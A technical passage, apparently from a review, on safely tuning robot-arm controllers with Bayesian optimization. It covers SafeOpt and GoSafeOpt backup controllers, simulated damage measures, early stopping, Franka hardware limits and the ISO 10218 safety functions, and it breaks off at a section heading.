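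### Learning from earlier tasks

Data from similar tasks on the same arm can serve the same purpose as a simulator, and it reflects the arm's real friction and motor delays. *Learning Skill-based Industrial Robot Tasks with User Priors* (2022) describes several ways to use such data in Bayesian optimization. Feurer and colleagues combined the statistical models from earlier tasks into one for the new task. Perrone and colleagues restricted the new search to a region based on the best settings from earlier tasks. When there is no earlier data, the engineer can write down a probability distribution for where the best setting is likely to be. Souza and colleagues combined such a distribution with the results of the trials.

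These methods mainly save trials, because they carry over information about where good settings lie but little about which settings are safe. Suppose the best stiffness scale for the made-up arm was between 0.7 and 0.9 with each of five light tools. Searching only that range for a sixth tool could still be dangerous. If the sixth tool is long and heavy, the arm may start shaking at 0.75, which would make most of the range unsafe.

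Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues addressed safe tuning in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022). *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) cites it as earlier work. Meta-learning a prior means using data from related tasks to set the Gaussian process's starting assumptions, such as its kernel, so the engineer doesn't have to guess them. This is appealing because safety proofs depend on those assumptions.

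A learned prior is limited by the range of behaviour in the earlier data. If every earlier run was safe, none of them entered the region where the arm shakes, so the data include only gentle changes in clearance. The learned length scale may then be too long near the point where shaking begins, which can cause violations even with a correct β. Data from a few crashes could make the prior safer, and a simulator that models shaking could supply them without breaking anything.

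### Predicting damage before a trial

An engineer can also use a simulator as a last check on each proposed trial. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* for a task in which one robot arm picks up a box of unknown weight and slipperiness and hands it to another.

Simulating the whole task for every possible weight and friction would take too long. The method therefore simulates it once with typical values and looks for the moments with the least margin. For the grip, it divides the friction force that the grasp needs by the most it can provide, so a value of 1 means the box is about to slip. For the motors, it compares the torque in use with the maximum. It then recalculates only those critical moments for many combinations of weight and friction θ, and averages the results:

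S = ∫ p(θ) g(θ) dθ

where p(θ) is how likely each combination is and g(θ) is the larger of the two ratios. If S is below 0.75 at every critical moment, the robot may go ahead.

In the simulated test, S was 0.733 at the critical moment for the grip and 0.781 at the one for the motors, so the method flagged the plan as unsafe. Johansson and colleagues then narrowed the assumed ranges of weight and friction, as if the robot had first tested the box with a careful push or lift. S fell to 0.319 for the grip and 0.367 for the motors, and the plan passed.

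However, an average can be low even when the risk is serious. If 30% of the possible boxes were certain to slip (a ratio of 1) and the rest had a ratio of 0.1, S would be 0.37 and the plan would pass easily. For a tuning trial near a person, the probability that the ratio reaches 1 would be a better test. The shortcut also assumes that the arm reaches each critical moment in the same position and at the same speed, whatever the box weighs. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption becomes unreliable when the real box is very different from the typical one. The method needs a well-calibrated simulator, and they tested it only in simulation.

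Slipping and motor overload are only two of the ways a trial can go wrong. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added a general measure of damage to two existing robot simulators. Every object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it through excessive force, heat, cold or contact with liquid. For mechanical damage, the loss at each time step is

d = Λ max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0).

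F∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a collision, and F⊥ is the force perpendicular to that direction, as when a gripper squeezes something that can't move. α and β are weights for the two kinds of force (this β is unrelated to the confidence width), E is the load the object can bear, and Λ sets how quickly the object loses health above that load.

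A policy with a high success rate can still be unsafe. GR00T, a general-purpose robot policy from NVIDIA, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%.

Someone has to enter E, Λ and the weights for each object, and the authors describe the formulas as approximations. Health is a running total, so a brief, hard blow can go unnoticed in it, and an engineer screening controller settings would also want to see the peak force.

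### Checking simulated safety on hardware

Balaji and colleagues also tested whether avoiding simulated damage prevents real accidents. People demonstrated tasks by steering a simulated robot, and the researchers trained policies to imitate them. One policy learned only from demonstrations in which no object's health fell below 95. The other learned from all the demonstrations by operators who could not see the damage readings.

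Both policies then ran on a real Franka Panda arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. Each policy had ten trials per task. The cautious policy behaved unsafely in 3 of its 20 trials, for example by knocking over a bottle or spilling water on the laptop, and the other policy did so in 15 of 20. The cautious policy completed the task in 15 trials and the other policy in 14.

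The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the simulated damage signal carried over to the real arm. But the test doesn't show how accurate the health values are. A real bottle has no health reading, so the researchers judged safety by watching for visible accidents, which would not have revealed an overloaded joint. The cautious policy's training data also included demonstrations by operators who could see the damage readings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those readings from the effect of the filter.

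An engineer who wants to screen settings in a simulator needs to know how often a setting that passes in simulation violates the constraint on the real arm. The hockey experiment comes close to measuring this. When the robot relied on the simulated scores, it violated the constraint in about 29% of trials. That figure comes from one simulator, one task and a target close to the limit, so it can't be applied to another arm.

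Measuring how often the simulator wrongly predicts that a setting is safe on a new arm means running settings that might fail, which is acceptable only if failure is harmless. For example, setting the software limit 10 cm from the wall during the test keeps a small violation from causing a collision. The test should include settings that the simulator places just inside the limit, because even a small error there can turn a predicted pass into a violation. The opposite error, rejecting a safe setting, is easier to miss because the arm never runs the rejected settings.

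## Interrupting a risky trial with a backup controller: the Franka arm experiment

The methods so far assess a setting before the arm moves and then let the trial run to its end. The computer can also check the arm during the trial, say a hundred times a second. If the hand is heading for the wall, the computer can switch to a backup controller, which is a setting that has already proved safe.

A backup controller lets the learner run settings that have no certificate. On the made-up arm with the long tool, SafeOpt could never get from 0.6 to the best stiffness scale, 1.0, because the scales between 0.8 and 0.9 are unsafe. With a backup controller, the learner can try 1.0 directly. If it tries 0.85, the backup takes over before the tool hits anything.

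Predicting whether a backup will work is difficult because a soft controller that follows the path safely from the usual starting position may be unable to stop a hand already moving fast toward the wall. The learner therefore has to determine which settings are safe from which states. A state describes what the arm is doing at one instant, such as the hand's position and velocity.

### Learning backups by starting in many states

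The algorithm in *GoSafe* learns this by experiment. It first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. It then starts the machine in other states that it can certify as safe and records which settings work from there. It tries uncertified settings only after that.

The test machine was a Furuta pendulum, and the learner tuned two gains. It spent 20 trials on SafeOpt and 100 on starting states. The backup took over in most of the uncertified trials that followed, but the learner eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The rod never fell. A search that only discouraged violations found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but with the 10 and 7 failures mentioned earlier.

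The quicker search is arguably the better choice for a pendulum, because a falling rod does little harm. Failures matter more on an arm, but the extra trials are also harder to carry out, and their number grows quickly with the number of state variables. A hand's position and velocity take six numbers to describe, so a grid with ten values for each has a million starting states.

### Storing the states of every safe trial

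GoSafeOpt, the successor by Sukhija and colleagues, gets its backups from trials it would run anyway. Its first stage, local safe exploration, runs SafeOpt and also records the states x_s that the arm passes through during each trial, each paired with the setting a_s in use. A single trial typically adds 50 to 100 pairs.

Each pair is a backup because every state on a safe path has a safe continuation. If a whole trial kept at least 5 cm of clearance, then so did the part after the third second, since a part can't contain a closer approach than the whole. Let g(a, x) be the smallest clearance in a trial that starts from state x with setting a. Then

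g(a_s, x_s) ≥ g(a_s, x₀) ≥ l(a_s)

where x₀ is the usual start and l(a_s) is SafeOpt's lower bound on the clearance.

For the stored pair to be useful later, the arm has to move the same way whenever it is in state x_s with setting a_s, however it got there. This is called the Markov property, and it holds if the state includes everything that affects the motion. A hand with the same position, velocity and controller then follows the same path whether the earlier stiffness scale was 0.6 or 1.2.

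The argument works for a constraint on the worst moment of a trial but not for one on a running total. An arm that uses most of its permitted total before switching to the backup controller can exceed the limit afterwards, even though the stored trial stayed within it.

### Deciding when to switch

A risky trial rarely passes exactly through a stored state, so the learner needs a rule for nearby ones. It uses a second Lipschitz constant, L_x, which limits how much clearance the rest of the trial can lose for each unit of difference in the state. If the arm is in state x, switching to a_s leaves a clearance of at least

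l(a_s) − L_x‖x − x_s‖.

Requiring this to stay above zero would be enough if the computer watched continuously. In practice it checks at intervals, and the state can change by up to some amount Ξ between checks. If the trial continues now, the arm may be farther from x_s by Ξ at the next check, and the backup still has to work from there. The trial may therefore continue only if some stored pair satisfies

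l(a_s) ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ)

for every safety constraint. When no pair does, the computer switches to the stored setting with the most clearance left, and that setting finishes the movement.

Suppose the stored margin l(a_s) is 5 cm, L_x is 1, and the hand moves at most 1 cm between checks. If we ignore velocity for now, the trial may continue while the hand is within 4 cm of the stored state.

| Check | Distance from the stored state | Least clearance after a switch | Decision |
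|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 cm | 3.2 cm | Continue |
| 2 | 2.7 cm | 2.3 cm | Continue |
| 3 | 3.6 cm | 1.4 cm | Continue |
| 4 | 4.4 cm | 0.6 cm | Switch |

If the distance at the third check had been exactly 4 cm, the hand could have been 5 cm away at the fourth. The backup would still have kept to the limit, but with no clearance to spare. If the hand can move 2 cm between checks, it could go from 3.6 cm to 5.6 cm, and the backup might break the limit by 0.6 cm.

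The states stored from a whole trial lie along its path, so a risky trial may continue only inside a tube around the safe paths. The tube has a radius of 4 cm in this example, and is wider for settings that kept a larger clearance.

### Searching outside the safe set

In the second stage, global exploration, the learner picks the uncertified setting whose safety is most uncertain and runs it under the switching rule. This setting is usually far from every earlier trial.

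If the trial finishes without a switch, the arm stayed inside the tube, so the setting is safe under the method's assumptions. The learner adds the setting to the safe set, stores the trial's states as new backups, and goes back to exploring locally, now around this setting.

If the backup takes over, the learner stops testing that setting for the time being and records the state where the switch happened. The setting may still be safe, because the arm may have left the tube without being at risk of hitting the wall. Whenever local exploration adds new backups, the learner rechecks the recorded states and can retry a setting if its state is now inside the tube.

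On the made-up arm, a stiffness scale of 1.0 moves the tool along almost the same path as 0.6, so the trial stays inside the tube and finishes. At 0.85 the vibration carries the tool out of the tube, and the controller with a scale of 0.6 takes over. The method can therefore reach safe settings beyond a range of unsafe ones, but only if they produce motions similar to those of the safe settings it started from. A setting that would swing the hand safely around the far side of an obstacle can't finish a trial, because there are no stored states there. Sukhija and colleagues argue that good settings tend to visit the same states as other safe ones, which is plausible for an arm following a fixed path.

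They prove that, under their assumptions, every trial in both stages is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The local stage still needs the bound on the RKHS norm that engineers can't supply. The switching rule depends less on this bound. A backup is a setting the arm has already run, so the model's uncertainty there is small and a wrong β changes l(a_s) only a little. The rule depends much more on L_x and Ξ.

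Waiting for the local stage to finish would take too many trials, so the learner alternates between short blocks of local and risky trials. Sukhija and colleagues tested different block lengths on a toy problem with one parameter. Blocks of five local trials gave faster progress than blocks of ten, because the learner reached the better region sooner. With one local trial followed by up to ten risky ones, the learner got stuck on a poor setting, probably because it had too few backups for the risky trials to finish.

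Wendl and colleagues say that their method and an earlier one, SAILR, treat a call to the backup as the end of the trial, whereas GoSafeOpt lets the backup complete the movement. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system learned from human feedback triggers a backup that steers toward recorded safe paths. This backup reduced errors, whereas having the original controller avoid the flagged region shifted the errors to the corners of obstacles.

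### Preparing the Franka arm

Before the first trial in their experiment beside the wall, Sukhija and colleagues used the simulator to find ranges for the kernel's parameters, β and the distances in the switching rule, all of which the learner takes as given. They then fixed β and adjusted the other numbers in what they call controlled safe experiments on the arm.

So the real arm had already run some trials before the learner's first one. The paper doesn't report how many there were, how the researchers kept them safe or whether they had to stop any. This matters because a clean record is easier to achieve after fitting the model to the arm, and anyone repeating the method on a new arm would also face the risks of those earlier trials.

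The main values from the appendix are in the table.

| Quantity | Value on the arm |
|---|---|
| Confidence width β | 3 |
| Length scale for each stiffness scale | 0.1 |
| Assumed noise in the score | 0.05 |
| Assumed noise in the safety measurement | 0.3 |
| Length scales for the hand's position | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Length scales for the hand's velocity | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Most local trials in a block | 20 |
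| Most risky trials in a block | 5 |

The β of 4 mentioned earlier comes from one of the simulated tasks, not from the arm.

The length scale of 0.1 makes local exploration slow. In the version of SafeOpt without L, with β at 3, a noise-free trial that measures a clearance as large as the typical variation s certifies settings only up to about 0.03 away. Moving a single stiffness scale from 0.6 to 1.2 would take nearly twenty steps of that size, and the arm had three scales to tune in 50 trials. This is a good reason to try jumping ahead even if the safe region has no gaps.

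### A simpler rule on the hardware

For the experiments, Sukhija and colleagues replaced the switching rule with a simpler one that compares distances and doesn't use L_x or Ξ. It sorts the stored states into two groups, those with a large safety margin (at least 1.1 in the paper's units) and those with a moderate one (0.9 to 1.1). Each group has its own maximum distance. As printed, the rule triggers the backup unless the arm is within that distance of at least one state in each group.

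The appendix gives these distances as correlations of 0.94 for the first group and 0.90 for the second. With the squared exponential kernel reported for this task, those correlations correspond to about 0.35 and 0.46 length scales. If positions are in metres, the hand could be about 11 or 14 cm from a stored state, provided its velocity matched. The states with the smaller margin get the longer distance, which is the reverse of the rule in the main text, so the labels may be swapped.

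The simpler rule keeps the safety guarantee if the maximum distance d for stored states with margin η satisfies

d ≤ η/L_x − Ξ.

With the earlier illustrative numbers, that again gives 5/1 − 1 = 4 cm. Sukhija and colleagues say suitable distances can be derived this way, but they took theirs from the simulator and the preparatory trials. They report no values for L_x or Ξ, so a reader can't check whether 11 or 14 cm was cautious or generous. Baumann and colleagues do give a Lipschitz constant, 1.75, for their algorithm on a Franka arm, but it limits the effect of changing the settings, not the state.

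To keep the calculations fast, the computer also cut the stored states to 500 once there were more than 1,000, choosing at random but favouring those with small margins.

### Fifty trials beside a wall

The learner started with all three stiffness scales at 0.6, half the permitted maximum of 1.2. The safety constraint kept the hand outside a box drawn around the wall. The box was larger than the wall, so a small violation would not have caused a collision, but the paper doesn't give the margin's size.

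The computer received the state 250 times a second and applied the switching rule 100 times a second during risky trials. Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm three times each, with 50 trials per run, and neither method violated the constraint in any trial.

GoSafeOpt found a considerably better controller. It tracked the path better than the manufacturer's controller, and its final stiffness scales were 1.2 in the x and y directions, compared with the manufacturer's 1.0. Both values are at the top of the permitted range, so an even stiffer controller might have scored higher. The paper doesn't give the final z scale or the factory stiffness, so readers can't convert the scales into newtons per metre.

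The backup controller took over at least once. A sequence of pictures shows the hand heading toward the wall during global exploration, then turning away after the switch. The paper doesn't report the total number of switches, which would be the most useful safety figure from the experiment.

It doesn't report the number of risky trials either. If the learner alternated between 20 local trials and 5 risky ones, a run of 50 would include about ten risky trials. The actual number could differ, because the learner stops exploring globally as soon as it finds a new safe setting and shortens the next local block when it finds none. On this rough estimate, only about 30 of the 150 trials tested the backup system, so the clean record is weaker evidence for the backup than it would be if all 150 had been risky.

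SafeOptSwarm had no backup and avoided violations equally well, so the experiment provides no evidence that a backup reduces them. The backup instead helped the learner find a better controller, with no observed loss of safety. Sukhija and colleagues couldn't show that this task had separate safe regions. The jump may have crossed a gap between two such regions, or it may have taken the learner quickly to settings that SafeOptSwarm would have reached with more trials.

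The safety constraint covered only the hand, so an elbow hitting the wall or an overloaded joint would not have counted as a violation.

### Failures among the certified trials

The simulated experiments are larger. In the first, a Franka arm had to reach a target position, and the learner tuned two parameters that set the balance between accuracy and effort. A grid search had shown two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and barely improved on its initial controller. GoSafeOpt found the other region, and its best score was within 0.007 of the best in the grid search.

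On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. GoSafeOpt had about four unsafe trials across 20 runs of 200 trials each. All of them happened during local exploration, with settings it had certified as safe. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

These failures point to a weakness in how the method uses its backups. The computer applies the switching rule only to uncertified settings, so nothing interrupts the trial when a certificate is wrong. An engineer could also leave the monitoring on during local exploration. This would interrupt some safe trials, especially those near the edge of the safe set, but that seems acceptable for an arm near a person. Sukhija and colleagues suggest increasing β instead, which would make the certificates more cautious and the search slower.

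In the second task, path following, the learner tuned four parameters, including the speed along the path. GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials, while expected improvement with constraints averaged more than fifteen. SafeOptSwarm also had no unsafe trials but found worse controllers than GoSafeOpt did.

### When the recorded state leaves something out

The argument for stored backups requires the state to contain everything that affects the rest of the motion. On the Franka arm, the recorded state was the position and velocity of the hand.

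That leaves out the elbow, whose position affects the apparent mass at the hand. A backup controller that stopped the hand in one posture may let it travel farther in another. The difference is probably small when every trial starts in the same posture and follows nearly the same path, but the proof doesn't account for it.

The missing time is a bigger problem, because the force on the hand depends on where the controller's moving target point is. Suppose the hand in a risky trial reaches a position one second later than it did in a stored trial, with the same velocity. The distance is then zero, so the rule classifies the stored continuation as safe. But the target point has moved on by, say, 10 cm, and a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pulls the hand toward it with an extra 20 newtons. If the path bends around the end of a wall, that pull could drag the hand across the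 corner.

In the simulated path-following task, Sukhija and colleagues fixed this problem by adding the arm's progress along the path to the state. The six length scales listed for the hardware cover only position and velocity, so the hardware rule apparently didn't account for progress. Adding it would take little extra computation, because GoSafeOpt doesn't explore a grid of states, but the backup would take over more often when the hand fell behind.

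Sensor error also makes the recorded state inaccurate, so for noisy readings Sukhija and colleagues replace Ξ in the rule with Ξ + d, where each reading is very likely to be within d/2 of the truth. If readings are accurate to 0.2 cm, then d is 0.4 cm, and the radius of the tube in the example shrinks from 4 to 3.6 cm. Each check still carries a small chance of a larger error. If that chance is 0.1% and the errors are independent, a ten-second trial with 1,000 checks has about a 63% chance of at least one. Most such errors would do no harm, but the guarantee is much weaker for a whole trial than for a single check.

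### How far the arm can move between checks

The bound Ξ has to hold for any controller the learner might try. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to estimate and suggest measuring it in controlled experiments, for example with the initial safe controller, or in a simulator.

Measuring only a soft controller can make the bound on velocity changes much too low. At 5 cm off the path, the soft and stiff controllers from the earlier example pull with 10 and 100 newtons. If the apparent mass at the hand is 5 kg, the soft controller changes the hand's velocity by 0.02 metres per second in the 10 milliseconds between checks, and the stiff one changes it by 0.2. An engineer who measured only the soft controller would therefore set the bound ten times too low. In the Franka experiment, the stiffest setting was twice as stiff as the seed, so the error would have been closer to a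 factor of two.

Calculating the bound from the arm's limits is safer. If the hand can't exceed 1.5 metres per second, it moves at most 1.5 cm in 10 milliseconds. The latest reading may be up to 4 milliseconds old when the check runs, which adds another 0.6 cm, and the motors need time to respond to the switch. Limits on force or acceleration give a similar bound on changes in velocity.

Velocity also affects L_x. Suppose the hand is at a stored position but moving toward the wall 0.3 metres per second faster than before. An ideal spring and damper with a 5 kg mass and no overshoot would let it travel about 1.7 cm farther at a stiffness of 200 and about 0.6 cm farther at 2,000. A soft controller is therefore poor at stopping a fast-moving hand, even though it is a gentle choice for the first trial, and the learner's earliest backups are likely to be soft.

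An error in L_x can be as serious as one in Ξ. If the true L_x in the worked example is 2, the rule should switch 1.5 cm from the stored state, not 4 cm. Switching at the third check in the table, 3.6 cm away, could already be too late, because the backup could break the limit by 2.2 cm.

In a later study, *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Widmer, Kang and colleagues used GoSafeOpt to tune six gains on a four-legged Unitree Go1 for two gaits. They ran 50 trials per gait in each of three runs and had no violations. They too caution that poorly chosen parameters for the backup model can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it altogether.

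### Starting from the same place

GoSafeOpt also assumes that every trial starts in the same known state. An industrial arm meets this assumption if it returns to the same pose before each trial. If the starting point varies, a controller certified as safe from one start may not be safe from another, and no monitor runs during local exploration to catch the difference. Sukhija and colleagues propose treating the starting state as a context, just as flying speed was a context in the drone experiments. The seed would then have to be safe from every possible starting state.

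A change to the arm itself affects all the stored pairs. If the gripper picks up a heavier tool, the same controller moves the hand differently from the same position and velocity, so the computer could switch to a backup that no longer stops the hand in time. Unless the model includes the tool's weight, the engineer has to discard the stored backups and start again from a seed that is safe with the new tool.

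## The order of hardware trials and the limits set outside the learner

When a new tool forces the engineer to start again from a safe seed, the learner shouldn't run the first trials. Someone first has to check that the seed works, measure the sensor noise and choose the numbers the learner takes as given. The table lists these steps in a sensible order, though published studies document only some of them.

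| Stage | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first controller in free space | If it is unstable, the arm has nothing to hit | Good practice |
| Repeat it several times | The spread of the results shows the noise | Recommended in a review |
| Measure how far the arm moves between checks | A backup controller must take over in time | Proposed for GoSafeOpt, but without reported values |
| Fix the learner's settings | The size of each step depends on them | Documented |
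| Explore, starting near the first controller | Similar settings usually behave alike | Documented |
| Re-test the winner | Its good score may be luck | Documented in some studies |

### Before and after the search

Franka, the arm's maker, tells users to check that the robot has enough free space before they run its example programs. The same precaution makes sense when testing a seed. Removing the wall is better than moving the path, because a different path can change the arm's posture and therefore its apparent mass. A free-space run can reveal shaking or a programming mistake, but a controller that is steady in free space may still bounce against metal.

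Stenger and colleagues recommend repeating the initial setting to find a plausible range for the noise. Ten repeats typically give the spread to within about a quarter of its true value, but they often miss rare events. If a cable snags in one run out of forty, ten repeats have a 78% chance of missing it.

The arm moves farther between checks when the computer checks it less often. In the pole-balancing experiment by He and colleagues, the Franka arm exchanged measurements and torque commands with the computer 1,000 times a second. A hand moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 mm between readings at that rate, and 1.5 cm at the 100 checks a second used beside the wall.

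Choosing the learner's settings on the real machine can itself be risky. In *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search*, Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske (2020) compared their method with an evolutionary search on a Furuta pendulum. They first tried the evolutionary search with three exploration widths in shortened hardware runs. With the widest, the pendulum often became unstable and came close to damaging the equipment, so they used a narrower one in the full experiment. They took their own method's setting from simulations.

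During exploration, the engineer can also limit how much of the arm changes at once. *Learning to Control Highly Accelerated Ballistic Movements on Muscular Robots* (2019) tunes a muscle-driven arm one joint at a time. Tracking was similar with hand-tuned and optimised parameters, so the other joints had roughly the same effect on the joint being tuned whichever parameters they used. Tuning one joint at a time keeps each search small, but on an arm where the joints interact more strongly, retuning the elbow could make a shoulder setting unsafe even though it had passed its own trials. Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, instead improved an initial set of gains for a seven-joint arm balancing a pole, in problems with two and four parameters.

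After the search, the highest score is a poor guide to the best setting because noise can inflate it. If 50 settings were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.22 too high on average. Stenger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the tested setting with the best model prediction. Re-testing that setting then gives a score without this selection bias. Fröhlich and colleagues estimated each final policy's performance from ten runs.

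### Keeping each trial close to earlier ones

Ordinary Bayesian optimization sent the made-up arm straight to a stiffness scale of 1.2 because the model knew nothing about that setting. Fröhlich and colleagues keep the same loop but exclude settings whose uncertainty is too large. The next trial must satisfy

σ(a) ≤ γs

where s is the typical variation in scores and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With γ at 1, the method is ordinary Bayesian optimization. With a squared exponential kernel and little noise, a single trial opens up the settings within a distance of

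r = ℓ√(−ln(1 − γ²)).

For a length scale ℓ of 0.2 and γ = 0.5, r is about 0.11. After the made-up arm's trials at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.73 at 1.0 and 0.99 at 1.2, so the rule excludes both. The upper confidence bound then selects 0.9, where the model predicts a score of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.39.

The rule sets no fixed limit, so if the scores keep looking promising, the search can continue through 1.0 and 1.1 to 1.2, where this arm shakes. It would get there on the fourth trial at the earliest instead of the first, which gives the engineer a chance to notice warning signs. Fröhlich and colleagues distinguish this caution from the safety that SafeOpt aims for.

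They do give an estimate of how bad the next trial could be. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

f(next setting) ≥ f(nearest tested setting) − rL.

They suggest estimating L from the steepest slope of the fitted model and acknowledge that the bound can fail if this estimate is too low. The step size r can also change, because their method re-estimates the length scale after every trial. If a few similar scores doubled the estimated length scale, r would double. Fixing the length scale would be safer on an arm near a wall.

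The method's advantage is that it can handle many parameters. In simulation, a seven-jointed Kuka arm learned to throw a basketball through a hoop by adjusting 112 parameters. The cautious search was the only one of four methods whose average score improved steadily, although one of the others found a slightly better final throw. On the real pendulum, the cautious search tuned the last layer of a neural network that had been trained in simulation. Over ten repetitions, it beat the evolutionary search in both average and final score. The paper does not report how often the rod fell.

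von Rohr and colleagues limit the size of each update instead. To tune d parameters, their method first runs d + 1 trials chosen to show which direction improves the score. It then changes the current setting a* by

a* ← a* + η∇μ(a*)

where ∇μ is the slope of the model's prediction and η scales the step. In their experiments, each step covered a quarter of a length scale at first and an eighth by the end. The method then runs the new setting. If that trial crashes, the search goes back to the earlier successful setting with the best predicted score. This fallback is reliable only if a setting that worked once always works, which may not be true on an arm with a snagging cable.

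They tested the method on a rig of connected water tanks, where an automatic stop ended any trial in which the water rose too high. With the limit at 7.5 litres, the method tuned two gains in 33 trials without a stop and reduced the tracking error by about a third. With the limit at 6.1 litres, it reached a similar result, but three trials ended in a stop, two while finding the direction and one while testing an update. The search was equally cautious both times, so the first run avoided stops largely because its limit was higher. In a third experiment, the method tuned five parameters in 54 trials without a stop and improved performance by about half.

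### Stopping a trial that is going badly

Small steps don't prevent a bad setting from shaking the arm for a whole trial. Stenger, Scheurenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, end a trial once it can no longer beat the best one so far. Their rule applies when the score is a running total of costs that are never negative, such as squared tracking error. The computer stops at the first time t for which

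c(1) + c(2) + … + c(t) ≥ J*

where J* is the lowest cost of any complete trial.

The shaking arm from earlier accumulated 11 units of cost per second. If the best complete trial had a cost of 40 units, the computer stops the arm after 3.6 seconds, but if the best had a cost of 100, it lets the arm shake for 9.1 seconds. The rule is therefore slowest early in the search, before the learner has found a good setting. It also responds only to cost, so to stop oscillation within a fraction of a second, the engineer would need a separate test, such as a limit on how often a joint reverses direction.

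The paper compares three ways to keep the low partial cost from misleading the learner:

- Treat the trial as a crash and give it a pessimistic score based on the model.
- Score every trial by how long it lasts before its cost reaches J*.
- Predict the cost of the missing part from trials that ran longer, and add it to the cost already measured.

Predicting the missing part of a trial stopped early was the most consistent method in simulation, so it was then used to tune two gains on a water-tank rig. The time needed to match the typical final result of a random search fell from 34 minutes to 22. After about 30 minutes, the results did not differ significantly from those of Bayesian optimization without early stopping. The time saved was measured, but wear and damage were not, so the benefit for an arm's gearboxes remains an inference.

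### Limits in the arm's own software

Some protections, such as the arm's torque limits, don't depend on the learner's model. According to Franka's *Robot and interface specifications*, the limit is 87 newton-metres at four joints and 12 at the other three. These limits do little to protect a person, because 87 newton-metres can produce a force of 174 newtons at half a metre from a joint, more than the stiff controller exerted in the earlier example.

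The same specifications limit the rate of change of the commanded torque to 1,000 newton-metres per second at each joint. The command can therefore change by up to 10 newton-metres in the 10 milliseconds between two checks of a backup system.

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* sets limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for programs that command joint motion. For programs that command torques, as an impedance controller does, it lists only one necessary condition, a limit on torque change, so an engineer can't assume that the limits on commanded motion will restrain such a controller.

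The permitted joint speed also falls near the end of a joint's range. Apart from a small safety offset, the formula from Franka Robotics is

maximum speed = √(2 × deceleration × remaining distance)

up to a fixed ceiling. This is the highest speed from which the joint can still stop in time. The limit protects the joint's end stop, but the arm's software doesn't know where the wall is. The engineer can apply the same formula to the hand. If the hand can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it should be moving no faster than 0.63 metres per second when it is 4 cm from the boundary of its permitted workspace. The boundary itself needs some extra clearance for delays.

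The arm's software can also detect collisions from unexpected torques and forces, using thresholds the user chooses. The interface described by ROS, a widely used set of robot software, takes lower and upper thresholds for seven joint torques and six force components, with separate values for acceleration phases. The software detects a collision only after contact has begun, so it can limit the harm but not prevent the impact.

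Franka Robotics lists the command that changes the collision thresholds alongside the commands that change the built-in controllers' stiffness, so a tuning program that can change the stiffness may also be able to raise the thresholds. This could happen through a bug or because someone wanted fewer interrupted trials. The engineer should set the thresholds before the search and block the learner's program from changing them.

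In a control call documented in ROS's *Class Robot*, the option that limits how quickly commands can change is off by default. The software rejects commands that are infinite or not a number, but a finite command can still be dangerous.

An older edition of Franka Emika's *Robot and interface specifications* describes an error that aborts a motion if the first commanded position differs from the arm's actual position. This prevents a sudden jump at the start. The check doesn't ensure that every trial starts from the same pose, because a program can read the current pose and begin there.

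### Stops, reduced speed and distance from people

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the robotics standards committees, summarises several safety functions from Part 2. Performance levels run from a to e, with e the most reliable.

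| Function | Status | What it does | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | Stops all hazardous functions | c |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | Stops the hazards that a protective device controls | d |
| Enabling function | Required under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Limits speed to at most 250 mm per second | d |

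A person presses the emergency stop, whereas a device such as a gate switch can trigger a protective stop. The enabling function usually requires someone to hold a switch for the arm to move. The emergency stop has a lower default level than the other functions, and it also depends on a person reacting in time. If reacting takes half a second, a hand moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 cm before the stop begins.

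The first part distinguishes between automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed modes. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that users should choose the mode with a selector that locks in each position or another restriction such as an access code. In an interview about the draft, KEBA, which makes robot controls, said that in manual reduced-speed mode, the speed of all but the weakest class of robots must be safely monitored.

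This suggests running the first tuning trials at reduced speed, with a person holding an enabling switch. At 250 mm per second, a robot hand with an apparent mass of 5 kg has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 5.6 joules at 1.5 metres per second. But it is hard to predict from a slow trial how the same setting will behave at full speed. Once the computer starts fast trials by itself, people should be outside a fence with an interlocked gate, or a monitoring system should stop the arm before they can reach it.

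Using a collaborative arm, which is built to work near people, doesn't remove this problem. The introduction to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) emphasises that only an application, not a robot alone, can be validated as collaborative. According to IBF Solutions, the standard's second part limits force and pressure during contact, and distinguishes between clamping a body part and pushing it aside. An engineer who wants to tune without a fence would have to show that every setting the learner may try stays within those limits, which is much harder than checking one finished controller.

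The standard applies to industrial workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults. A robot arm in a university lab can hit a person just as hard, but the lab may not fit that description.

### When a limit changes the score

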